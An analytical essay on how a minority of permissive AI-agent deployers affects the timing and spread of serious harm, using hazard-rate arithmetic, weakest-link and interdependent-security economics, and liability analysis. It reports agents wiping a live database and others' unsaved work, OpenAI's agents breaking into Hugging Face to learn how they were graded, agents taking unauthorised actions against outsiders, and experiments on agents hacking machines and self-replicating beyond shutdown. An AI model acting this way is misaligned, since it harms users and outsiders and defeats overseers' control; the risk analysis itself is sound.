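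About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and one ran a command that discards changes. Similar mistakes have wiped other people's files, but this one did little damage because the agents had only just started. Sumner told them not to use such commands. For the most demanding tests, he wanted stronger isolation than an instruction could provide, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processing power they could use. The machine still crashed several times. The team also knows of 19 things that the rewrite broke, and has fixed them all.

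Willison (2026), a software developer, described the project as extremely sophisticated. The success story comes from an interested party, though, since Anthropic owns Bun and Sumner was using one of its unreleased models. Most firms also don't have a million automated checks ready to use. Still, the case shows that figures on autonomy aren't enough to identify the dangerous deployers, because Sumner would look extreme by almost any measure of how much work he delegated, while the founder of PocketOS would look ordinary.

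### What the data leave out

Good public figures exist on adoption, but the detailed evidence on what people let agents do comes mostly from companies with something to sell. The Census Bureau is a government agency, and research foundations and a public research council helped to fund Yotzov and colleagues. McKinsey's survey comes from a firm that sells advice on AI, Ramp publishes data about its own customers, and Anthropic studied its own product. Anthropic is open about the limits of its study, but outsiders can't check its conclusions against the records.

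Some of the people most likely to be permissive are also missing from the data. The Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses with employees (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026), so it excludes hobbyists and founders who work alone. No central records cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Ramp's data can miss free tools and employees' personal subscriptions, and therefore much shadow use.

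None of these sources reports how many firms let an agent change live systems without supervision. A more useful survey would ask whether an agent can delete the firm's live data without anyone's approval, and whether the backups would survive. Some firms would still answer incorrectly, as the founder of PocketOS probably would have the day before his accident.

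## How can a small minority set the date of the first serious harm?

Whether a permissive deployer is likely to have the first serious accident depends on how many permissive deployers there are for each careful one, and on how much more often they have accidents. Even without a count of permissive deployers, simple arithmetic can show how high these two ratios would have to be. A difference in the size of the two groups' accidents can reverse the result.

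### Adding up the hazard rates

Suppose that each deployer has incidents at its own constant hazard rate, and that one deployer's incidents don't affect another's. The expected wait for the first incident anywhere is then one divided by the sum of all the hazard rates:

expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Here λ₁ is the first deployer's hazard rate, λ₂ is the second's, and so on. Sigman's lecture notes, *Review of the exponential distribution* (2016), illustrate the rule with two computer monitors. One lasts four years on average, so it fails at a rate of 0.25 a year. The other lasts two years on average, so its rate is 0.5. The rates add up to 0.75, so the expected wait until the first failure is 1/0.75 years, or 16 months, which is shorter than either monitor's average life. Each monitor's chance of failing first is its share of the total rate, which is one in three for the four-year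 monitor.

The same rule works for a thousand deployers. Suppose 990 are careful and have 0.0005 incidents a year each, or one every 2,000 years. The other ten are permissive and have 0.1 a year each, or one every ten years. These rates are invented, and for now every incident does the same damage. Together, the careful deployers should expect 0.495 incidents a year and the permissive ones 1.0, for a total of 1.495. The expected wait for the first incident is therefore about 8 months. The permissive 1% account for 67% of the expected incidents, so they have a 67% chance of causing the first one. Without them, the expected wait would be about two years.

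This can happen even if none of the ten looks dangerous. Each has about a 90% chance of getting through a given year without an incident, so its founder could reasonably think the risk is small.

The expected wait is an average, so the first serious harm could come much earlier or later. In this example, the chance of no serious harm in the first year is 22%.

### The break-even ratio

If the permissive deployers' rate is 0.01 instead of 0.1, each still has 20 times as many incidents as a careful deployer, but together they account for only 17% of the hazard. The first serious harm then probably comes from the careful majority.

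If 990 deployers are careful and 10 are permissive, the two groups contribute equally to the hazard when the permissive accident rate is 99 times the careful rate. In general, if permissive deployers are a share *s* of the total, this break-even ratio is (1 − *s*)/*s*. The ratio is 19 for a permissive share of 5% and 999 for a share of 0.1%.

| Scenario | Careful deployers' incidents per year | Permissive deployers' incidents per year | Expected wait | Permissive share of hazard |
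|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.495 | 1.0 | 8 months | 67% |
| No permissive deployers | 0.495 | 0 | 24 months | 0% |
| Permissive rate of 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 20 months | 17% |
| Ten times as many careful deployers | 4.95 | 1.0 | 2 months | 17% |
| Only 200 careful deployers | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11 months | 91% |

Growth among careful deployers can overturn the original result. With 9,900 of them, the break-even ratio rises to 990, above the permissive deployers' ratio of 200. The permissive deployers are as dangerous as before, and on their own would still expect an incident within a year, but there are now so many careful deployers that one of them will probably have an accident first.

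When a minority of firms supplies most of the hazard, slow adoption by the rest delays the first serious harm only a little. In the last row, only 200 of the 990 careful firms have started using agents, and the expected wait is 11 months, just three months longer than if all of them had.

### Adding severity

Now suppose that an incident causes a loss of 50 units at a careful firm and 1 unit at a permissive deployer, perhaps because the careful firms are larger. The permissive deployers are still likely to have the first incident. But the careful firms together would expect to lose 24.75 units a year (0.495 × 50), about 96% of all expected losses, while the permissive deployers would expect to lose 1 unit. For the permissive deployers to cause half the expected losses, their accident rate would have to be 4,950 times the careful firms' rate.

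If only damage of 50 units or more counts as serious, and permissive deployers can't reach anything worth that much, they drop out of the calculation and the expected wait for the first serious harm returns to about two years. In less clear-cut cases, we can multiply each hazard rate by the chance that an incident reaches the threshold. The ratio of 200 in the original example is only about twice the break-even ratio, so the minority is no longer the more likely source of the first serious harm if its incidents are less than about half as likely as the careful firms' incidents to reach the threshold. Whether they are depends on what access permissive deployers have.

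### What ratios are realistic?

A survey of companies using AI found a ratio far below 99. Teleport (2026), which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems, based its report on interviews with 205 security and platform leaders. InfoQ's *Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise in Security Incidents* (2026) gives the main result, which is that 76% of organisations that gave AI systems broad permissions had incidents, compared with 17% of those that gave them only the access a task required.

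That is a ratio of 4.5 to 1, but the ratio of hazard rates is probably higher, because a firm with twenty incidents counts only once in the 76%. If each group had incidents at a constant rate over the same period, the ratio of hazard rates would be about 7.7 to 1. At that ratio, a permissive 1% of deployers would account for only about 7% of the hazard. Permissive deployers would have to be about 12% of all deployers to account for half of it.

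Teleport's figures probably don't describe the most permissive firms, though. In the whole sample, 59% of respondents reported or strongly suspected an incident. That is much closer to 76% than to 17%, which suggests that broad permissions were common. The most permissive 1% could be far worse than the average firm with broad permissions. Teleport also has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells a remedy for the problem.

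Medicine has much better records, and they show how little a very small group can contribute even when its members are unusually risky. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) covered all 881,876 physicians licensed in the United States. The 1,214 physicians with three or more paid claims in one five-year period were 11.2 times as likely to have a paid claim in the next five years as those with none. But they made up only about 1.3% of the physicians with a claim in the second period, while 83% of that group had no paid claims in the first. To account for half, a group that small would have needed a ratio of more than 700.

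Aviation data suggest that one group's accident rate can be hundreds of times another's. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* puts the 2024 fatal accident rate at 0.721 per 100,000 flight hours for American general aviation, which includes most private flying, and at 0.0 for scheduled major airlines. A ratio can't be calculated from a year with no fatal airline accidents, but the 2018 counts in NTSB's *Aviation Data & Stats* are also very uneven, with 224 fatal accidents in general aviation and one among the large air carriers. Airlines differ from private pilots in training, equipment and regulation all at once. Permissive deployers might differ as much from careful ones if they are lax about approvals, supervision and access together. The 224 accidents also illustrate the point about severity, since they killed 379 people, fewer than two each, and a single airliner can carry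 hundreds.

The hazard rates for AI agents are even less certain than the ratio. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published two surveys within a week. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, while *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) puts the figure at 65%. Even the lower figure implies a rate over 1,000 times that of the careful deployers in the example. If 990 firms had incidents at that rate, the expected wait for the first would be about 14 hours. The low rates in the example therefore make sense only for rare, serious incidents, and these surveys don't measure how often those happen.

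Public records of incidents can't supply the missing ratio either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 disclosed events. Among the records in which a generative AI system had acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about systems that needed approval. These percentages don't show how much riskier one kind of system is, because, as Kumar and colleagues warn, nobody knows how many of each kind were in use. The events also became public in different ways. Only two of the records about systems that needed approval came from real-world attacks or from failures without an attacker, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems. Most of the others described vulnerabilities or demonstrations in which nobody was hurt.

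### If accidents have a common cause

Adding the hazard rates is correct only if deployers have accidents independently. Suppose instead that the ten permissive deployers use the same product, and that all their incidents come from faulty updates, which hit all ten at once about once in ten years. Each still has a hazard rate of 0.1, and together they still average one incident a year. But their incidents now come ten at a time, so the expected wait for the first incident at any deployer rises from 8 months to 20, and a careful deployer will probably have it.

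*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides some evidence on how much deployers' accidents have in common. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and tested agents based on five models from four developers. Depending on the model, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Without the condition that the report had blamed, they repeated it in at most 1% of runs. In one incident, that condition was a set of software tests that used the company's live database, and current models wiped the data in about half of the runs.

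Using different models doesn't make deployers' failures fully independent, because many models make the same mistake in the same conditions. But these conditions are part of each deployer's own set-up, and there is usually no reason for many deployers to run into them on the same day. Attackers could make many deployers fail together by targeting them at once, but Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. For accidents without an attacker, independence seems a reasonable approximation, though less so when one deployer's accident can spread to others.

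### If hazard rates change or are unknown

Hazard rates are unlikely to stay constant, given how quickly the longest turns in Claude Code grew. An increase matters less if the first incident is already likely to come soon. In the original example, there is an even chance of an incident within 5.6 months. If every hazard rate doubled each year, that time would fall only to 4.8 months. Without the permissive deployers, the same doubling would reduce it from 17 months to 12.

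If we are uncertain about the permissive rate, putting its average into the formula makes the first incident seem too close. Suppose we think the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. The wait is 8 months at the higher rate and 20 at the lower one, so the average wait is about 14 months. The formula gives only 11 to 12 months if we use the average rate, 0.055. A year without an incident would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 71%.

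### The unilateralist's curse

The hazard model assumes that some deployers are permissive. One explanation for why there will usually be some comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts only if the action seems beneficial, but each judges its value separately and with some error. If the action is in fact harmful, the group is safe only if no member overestimates its value enough to act. The more members there are, the less likely that is.

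If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one acts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people each independently have a 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 40%. With a hundred people, it is over 99%. The outcome can be bad even when the average judgement is sound, because it depends on the most optimistic person. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most reviled pest.

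Careless deployment partly fits this account. Permissive deployers mean no harm, and they mostly decide for themselves how much access is safe. Those who go furthest will tend to be the ones who most underestimate the danger. In Teleport's survey, the organisations most confident about their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones, which is consistent with this pattern. The survey doesn't establish why, and confidence may have led to carelessness in other ways.

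The model fits poorly in other respects. Bostrom and colleagues assume a single shared action whose value is the same whoever takes it, so it matters only whether anyone does. Thousands of firms giving agents access are taking separate actions, whose value depends a great deal on who takes them. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun went well partly because he had a million automated checks, and a founder who copied him without tests would be taking a greater risk. Most permissive deployments also end without serious harm, so the 5% in the formula would have to be the chance that a firm is permissive and then has a serious accident, not just the chance that it is permissive.

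Firms' motives also differ from those of the people in the model, who care about everyone's losses. A firm may judge its own risk accurately and still go ahead because others would bear most of the damage, so better judgement wouldn't solve the problem.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people should be more reluctant to act when many others could have acted and haven't. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. That is good advice for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful open-weight model, since one release makes the model available to everyone and nobody can reliably take it back. It would be too strict for an ordinary firm deciding whether its agent may edit a spreadsheet, because a mistake would mostly hurt the firm itself.

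## When does one careless deployer endanger everyone else?

A permissive deployer can make the first serious accident happen sooner without endangering any other deployer. If an agent deletes its owner's only copy of a project, society's total losses go up, but other firms are as safe as before. In other cases, one deployer's carelessness harms firms that did everything right, including firms that don't use agents at all. Economists worked out much of the theory behind this difference decades ago, using city walls, airlines and computer networks as examples.

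### Three ways that efforts combine

A group's shared level of safety can depend on its members' efforts in three basic ways, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the strength of the city wall depends on how much work the builders do in total, the sum of their efforts matters. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch of the wall, only the minimum effort matters, which makes it a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, the maximum effort matters, which economists call the best-shot case.

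In Varian's model, each participant adds effort until one more unit would cost more than the extra safety is worth to them, ignoring what it is worth to everyone else.

Suppose ten firms share a system and the chance of failure is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort that counts. Each firm values a working system at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort. A firm acting alone would stop when the chance of failure fell to 10%. If the sum of efforts matters, the best result for the group is a 1% chance of failure, because each unit of effort benefits all ten firms. But the group stops at 10%, since no firm gains by paying for more. If the firms differ, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free ride. The best-shot case works out the same way.

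Free riding is less of a problem with a weakest link, because the least careful firm determines the result and no firm can rely on another's effort. Raising the minimum also requires all ten firms to spend more, so a 10% chance of failure is now best for the group as well as for each firm. Varian shows that the same level of care is best for both with any number of identical firms, provided they settle on the best of the possible outcomes. They might not, since a firm that expects the others to be careless has no reason to be careful.

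The shortfall returns when effort costs some firms more than others. Suppose it costs one of the ten firms 3 per unit, perhaps because that firm has no staff to spare for checking. That firm stops adding effort once the chance of failure is down to 30%, and the other nine have no reason to do better, although 12% would be best for the group. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain participants, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom effort is very expensive. This finding is the theoretical version of the worry about permissive deployers.

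Laboratory experiments give the theory some support. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people who took turns behaved much as the theory predicts in all three cases, while people who chose simultaneously did so only partly. Most real systems are less extreme than these examples. Cornes (2007) analyses "weaker link" cases, in which one participant's low effort does more damage than another's high effort can offset, but does not decide the outcome alone.

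The phrase "weakest link" is also used in a separate sense, for a single system of several agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) argues that such a system is only about as safe as its weakest member.

### When a neighbour is careless

Unlike Varian's participants, who share one system, firms that deploy agents mostly have their own, but they can still harm one another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, model this with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags but has no time to screen those transferred from other airlines. Their example of the danger is Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988. Terrorists had checked the bag in at Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

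The model also applies without an attacker. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a sequel also called *Interdependent Security*, cite the August 2003 power failures, which began in Ohio and had their worst effects hundreds of miles away.

In the simplest version there are two identical firms. Each can pay a cost *c* to remove its direct risk, which is a probability *p* of losing an amount *L*. Paying does not protect it from its neighbour. If the neighbour hasn't paid, there is a probability *q* that the neighbour's carelessness will cause the firm the same loss. Kunreuther and Heal use *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185, which gives the firm these expected costs:

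| | Neighbour takes care | Neighbour is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 185 | 285 |
| Firm is careless | 200 | 280 |

If the neighbour takes care, the firm's expected cost is 185 with care and 200 without, so it takes care too. It does so whenever *c* is below *pL*, which is 200. If the neighbour is careless, the firm's expected cost is 285 with care and 280 without, so it doesn't take care. It would do so only if *c* were below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 180.

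Taking precautions is worth 20 less to a firm with a careless neighbour because the model assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once, as a plane can't be destroyed twice. There is a 2% chance that the firm's carelessness and its neighbour's would each be enough to cause the loss, and in that case the firm's precautions save it nothing.

At a cost of 185, the outcome is therefore stable if every firm takes care or if none does. Two careless firms would each save 95 if they both changed, but neither gains by changing alone. If somebody persuades one to take care, the other will follow on its own. Economists call this tipping. It can also go the other way, so one careless firm may both harm its neighbour directly and remove the neighbour's reason to be careful.

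Tipping can occur only if care costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, a firm takes care whatever its neighbour does. If care costs 250, neither firm pays for it, even though both would be better off paying 250 each than losing 280 each through mutual neglect. Persuading one firm to take care doesn't help in that case, because the other still prefers to save its money.

### How far the harm spreads

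Tipping is possible over only a narrow range of costs when there are two firms, but the range is much wider if one careless firm can harm many others at once. In an earlier draft, Kunreuther and Heal contrast luggage with a computer network. A bag can blow up only one plane, but an intruder who gets in through one unprotected computer may be able to reach all the rest. If *m* neighbours are careless and any of them can infect the whole network, a firm takes care only if *c* is below *pL*(1 − *q*)^*m*. With the same numbers as before, that limit is 200 with no careless neighbours, about 70 with ten and about 1 with fifty, at which point almost no precaution is worth its cost to the firm.

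In the airline case, by contrast, the limit never falls below 180, no matter how many airlines are careless, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one other airline's plane.

Getting some of the firms in a network to take care can be enough to make the rest do so too. Suppose eleven careless firms share a network, and care costs each of them 100. Each has ten careless neighbours, so none will pay more than about 70 for care. If a regulator or a large customer can get four of them to take care, each of the other seven has only six careless neighbours and will pay up to about 106. Taking care is now worth the cost, and each firm that takes care raises the amount the others will pay. Once all eleven are careful, each will pay up to 200, so they no longer need outside pressure. Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade.

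These results depend on the firms being fairly similar. A firm whose cost of care is above *pL* will stay careless even if everyone else reforms. Kunreuther and Heal show that two firms that differ in this way can settle into a stable arrangement where only one pays for care and still bears the risk from the other. I think this describes the most permissive deployers better than the tipping story does. A founder who underestimates *p*, or who would lose little in an accident, may see no reason to become careful just because others have.

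Tipping also depends on the assumption that a loss can happen only once. That is reasonable for a database that two agents might wipe, but it fits mistaken payments or leaked records poorly, because a second accident makes matters worse. In Heal and Kunreuther's general model, if losses from different sources add up, the firm takes care whenever *c* is below *pL*. Its neighbour's carelessness still costs it money but no longer affects that decision, so tipping disappears.

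Tipping doesn't occur either if a precaution also protects against other people's carelessness. Heal and Kunreuther's examples are a fully effective vaccine and the Israeli airline El Al, which screened transferred bags as well as its own. In these cases, careless neighbours make protection more worthwhile. A backup that no agent can touch works partly this way, because it saves the data whether the firm's own agent or someone else's deleted it. But unlike a vaccine, which also keeps the recipient from infecting others, a backup doesn't stop the firm's agent from harming other people.

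### What connects deployers of agents

One deployer's accident can harm another deployer only if the two are connected in some way. Four kinds of connection seem especially relevant for agents, and they resemble different parts of the theory.

Shared software packages are the closest match to Kunreuther and Heal's computer network. Programs commonly rely on packages of code that other people maintain. If a maintainer lets an agent publish updates without checking them, a faulty update can reach every firm that installs it, however carefully those firms supervise their own agents. Finding the fault is a best-shot problem, because one user who notices it can warn all the others. Each user may therefore leave the checking to others, so a package can have both a careless maintainer and free-riding users.

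Leaked credentials can create a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten contractors each have a login to the same client's system and let an agent use it. The client is roughly as safe as its least careful contractor, unless it limits what each login can do. A leak usually does harm only if somebody then uses the credentials, which often takes a second mistake or an attacker.

A deployer that holds customers' data can harm people who have no say in how it runs its agents. For example, the car rental companies that used PocketOS's software depended on the database that PocketOS's agent wiped. Most of Kunreuther and Heal's analysis doesn't apply here, because the customers aren't making a similar decision about their own agents. They can ask questions before they buy and keep their own copies of the data, but their caution can't tip the deployer into being careful. The damage is usually limited to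 one deployer's customers, who may number a handful or millions.

Finally, an agent can act directly on outsiders' systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The deployer and its victim need no prior relationship. An agent can also cause trouble for outsiders without breaking into anything, by sending thousands of messages or filling in forms on other organisations' websites.

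If none of these connections exists, the weakest-link picture is wrong. When each of a thousand firms has agents that can reach only its own files, each firm's precautions protect only itself, and society's total loss is the sum of the firms' own losses. One reckless firm adds to that sum and, by the hazard-rate arithmetic, may well have the first accident, but making it careful would not make the other 999 any safer. Regulators who mistakenly believe that it endangers everyone could spend too much on the few most careless deployers and too little on ordinary ones.

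Where connections do exist, a firm can't protect itself just by adopting agents slowly. A hospital with no agents has no direct risk from them, so its *p* is zero in the model, but its risk from a careless software supplier is the same as if it used agents every day. The adoption surveys would count this hospital as a non-user and miss its exposure to agents that other organisations run.

Firms can also partly choose how connected they are. The hospital could wait a few days before installing updates, give its suppliers narrower access and keep its own backups. These steps reduce *q* even if the hospital never finds out which supplier is careless.

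### Private gains and shared losses

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine why a firm might give AI too much access even if it judges its own risks correctly. In both, some of the damage falls on people other than the deployer that caused it (an externality).

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

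(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*

The first two terms are the benefits of deployment minus the growing cost of reorganising around it. Benefits increase with the AI's capability, θ, and with how well prepared the firm is, μ. The third term is the expected loss from a security breach. The fraction in brackets is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. λ measures how costly a breach is.

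The crucial assumption is that more capable AI comes with more access, so the loss from a breach grows with θ. Choi does not claim that this is always true. A firm can break the link by giving each system only the access its task requires. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, but acknowledges that such surveys are consistent with the assumption and do not prove it.

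Choi's main result is that a firm may rationally respond to better AI by deploying less of it when breaches are damaging enough. The extra expected damage outweighs the extra productivity, even after the firm adjusts its security spending. This may be another reason why firms with a lot to lose, such as banks and hospitals, adopt AI slowly.

Losses that fall on others widen the range of conditions in which better AI should reduce deployment from society's point of view. The firm, however, doesn't count those losses. If it chooses its security spending optimally and λθ is above 1, its best level of deployment according to the profit formula is

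α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Suppose μ is 10, and λ is 4 for the firm but 9 once we include everyone else's losses. When θ is 4, the firm chooses a deployment level of 7, while the best level for society is 3. If θ then rises to 6.25, the firm's level rises slightly, to 7.25, but the best level for society falls to 2.25. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how an improvement in AI can widen the gap between the level a firm chooses and the level that is best for society.

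*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) assumes that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while checking the result remains limited by human time and experience. A growing range of tasks is therefore cheap for agents to do but too expensive for people to check. The paper calls this range the "Runaway Risk Zone" and argues that it becomes rational for a firm there to deploy agents without verifying their work, because the firm keeps the gains and shares the risk with everyone else.

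Suppose checking an agent's work costs a firm 100 a month and would prevent expected losses of 500. If the firm would pay for all 500, it should check. If it would pay for only 50 and its customers would bear the rest, it saves money by not checking.

Catalini and colleagues include more than accidents in their "Trojan Horse" externality. It also covers work that scores well on whatever a firm measures but isn't what people wanted. They are pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because the two may have the same blind spots. But their assumption about human time seems too strong for some work. When Jarred Sumner's agents rewrote Bun, existing automated tests did much of the checking. The assumption is more plausible for work without such tests, which includes most work in a typical office.

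Both papers work out what firms would do under certain assumptions, without measuring how much excess risk firms are taking. The size of that excess depends on quantities that nobody has estimated well, such as the share of agents' damage that falls on outsiders.

### Making the careless deployer pay

The standard economic remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes a loss pay for it. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare but very large losses. In the example above, a firm that had to compensate its customers in full would find it worthwhile to check its agents' work.

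Kunreuther and Heal's earlier draft shows that the payment can sometimes be small. In their two-firm example, a tax of just over 5 on each careless firm would make care the better choice even beside a careless neighbour. Both firms would then take care, so neither would pay the tax and each would be 95 better off. The tax can be this small only because care costs 185, which is close to the limit of 180. If care cost 250, the tax would have to be just over 70.

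They are less hopeful about ordinary insurance and lawsuits. An insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them, so the careless neighbour's premium doesn't rise. It may also be hard to prove where a loss came from. This could be worse with agents if a firm can't tell whether its own agent, a supplier's agent or an employee used a particular password.

The best liability rule also depends on how efforts combine. If safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, Varian finds that the participant who can prevent failure most cheaply should pay for the others' losses. If it depends on the weakest link, everyone needs to be careful. Making whoever causes a loss pay for it regardless of fault then doesn't work in general, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to take care. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a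 standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. For agents, the standard might include separate backups and limited access. Neither rule does much to deter a startup whose agent could cause losses far greater than its assets, because the startup couldn't pay for them.

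## Which risks grow with total use, and which need only one deployer?

One firm that uses agents carelessly can wipe its own data, and sometimes other firms' data, but it can't put a tenth of a country's workers out of a job. Slow adoption by typical firms is therefore reassuring about some risks from agents but almost irrelevant to others. The table sorts six kinds of risk by their main driver.

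| Risk | Main driver | Could one permissive deployer cause it? | Does slow adoption by typical firms delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent damages its own deployer | Number of deployments, weighted by carelessness | Yes | Only as far as typical firms add to the hazard |
| An agent harms outsiders | Permissive deployers with connections to others | Yes | A little |
| An agent spreads or keeps itself running | The most capable model that a permissive deployer has | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Hardly at all |
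| Many agents fail at once | Number of deployments that share a model | No, but one supplier could | Yes |
| Agents interact harmfully | Density of agents in one place | Only if many other agents are active there | Yes, except where agents cluster early |
| Job loss, dependence and loss of human influence | Total use | No | Yes |

An event can belong in more than one row. For example, if an agent escaped from a startup and disrupted a market full of other agents, the startup's carelessness and the number of agents in the market would both have contributed.

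### Accidents at home and next door

Damage to deployers' own systems follows the hazard-rate arithmetic, so slow adoption by careful firms prevents only their own share of the expected accidents.

Agents can harm outsiders only if they also have a route out of the deployer's own systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided one in a cybersecurity exercise, giving agents open internet access and switching off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and being slow to adopt agents did not protect these targets.

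### An agent that keeps itself running

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and run there would need only one deployer to start it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation might believe it had shut its agents down while copies kept running elsewhere. Once the copies had spread, no single party could enforce a shutdown. The framework places this risk at the edge of what rules for deployers can address.

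AISI has used RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to measure some of the skills involved. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

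AISI considered these models unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The test tasks were simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the later stages, which involve installing a copy on a new computer and keeping access to it. AISI explains that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, though a model that can do them all might still fail to.

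A newer experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both were copying an open-weight model rather than themselves. A small open-weight model that needs only one data-centre chip copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others in under three hours without further human help.

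But the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no layers of defence, and the researchers told the agents where to look. In the real world, an agent would have to find vulnerable computers with suitable chips, which are still a small fraction of computers on the internet. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

These experiments test whether agents can replicate when told to, and by the end of 2025 AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. A deployer who means no harm would have a problem only if its agent began copying itself as a means to some other goal. That is easier to imagine now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded, but copying themselves would go a step beyond what those agents did.

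An agent could also sustain itself without breaking into anything. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent their own servers and pay in Bitcoin, after a person launches the first one. The project tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale release. A model might also train its successor. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small models could reproduce and improve through selection, but judges that large ones can't yet feasibly do so by teaching their offspring. That obstacle wouldn't stop an agent from copying an open-weight model's files.

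### How many agents does one deployer need?

Making one copy is not enough for an agent to spread, because defenders also shut copies down. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this with an equation from ecology. In each round, agents try to add to their number by taking over computing resources. If an attempt has a probability *p* of success, each success adds κ agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost, then the expected change in a population of *N* agents is

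*N*(κ*p* − μ)

The population grows if *p* is above μ/κ. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, so agents need a 20% success rate to replace losses. With a success rate of 10%, a population of 100 would add ten agents and lose 20, shrinking by 10%. A population of 1,000 would add 100 and lose 200, which is also a 10% fall. So if the agents work separately, whether the population grows depends on their individual ability and not on how many there are.

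If they work together, a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. The population then grows only above a critical size:

*N*\* = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much they gain from collaborating. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to sustain their population. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a thousand of the same agents would be safe.

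If a risk arises only when a group of agents reaches a critical size, some deployers may run too few agents to cause it alone. A hobbyist running three agents might be far below that size, while a large AI developer using the same model could be above it. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, although its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

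The figure of 463 comes from invented inputs, and nobody knows whether any existing population is near its critical size. The model also assumes that targets never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions make growth look easier than it probably is. The more secure conclusion is that tests of a few agents can't rule out a danger that appears only among many agents.

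### When many agents share a supplier

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. It affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of those running Windows, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*. But it hit businesses providing critical services hardest, according to Fortune (2024). The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at America's 500 largest companies alone, as ITPro reported in *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

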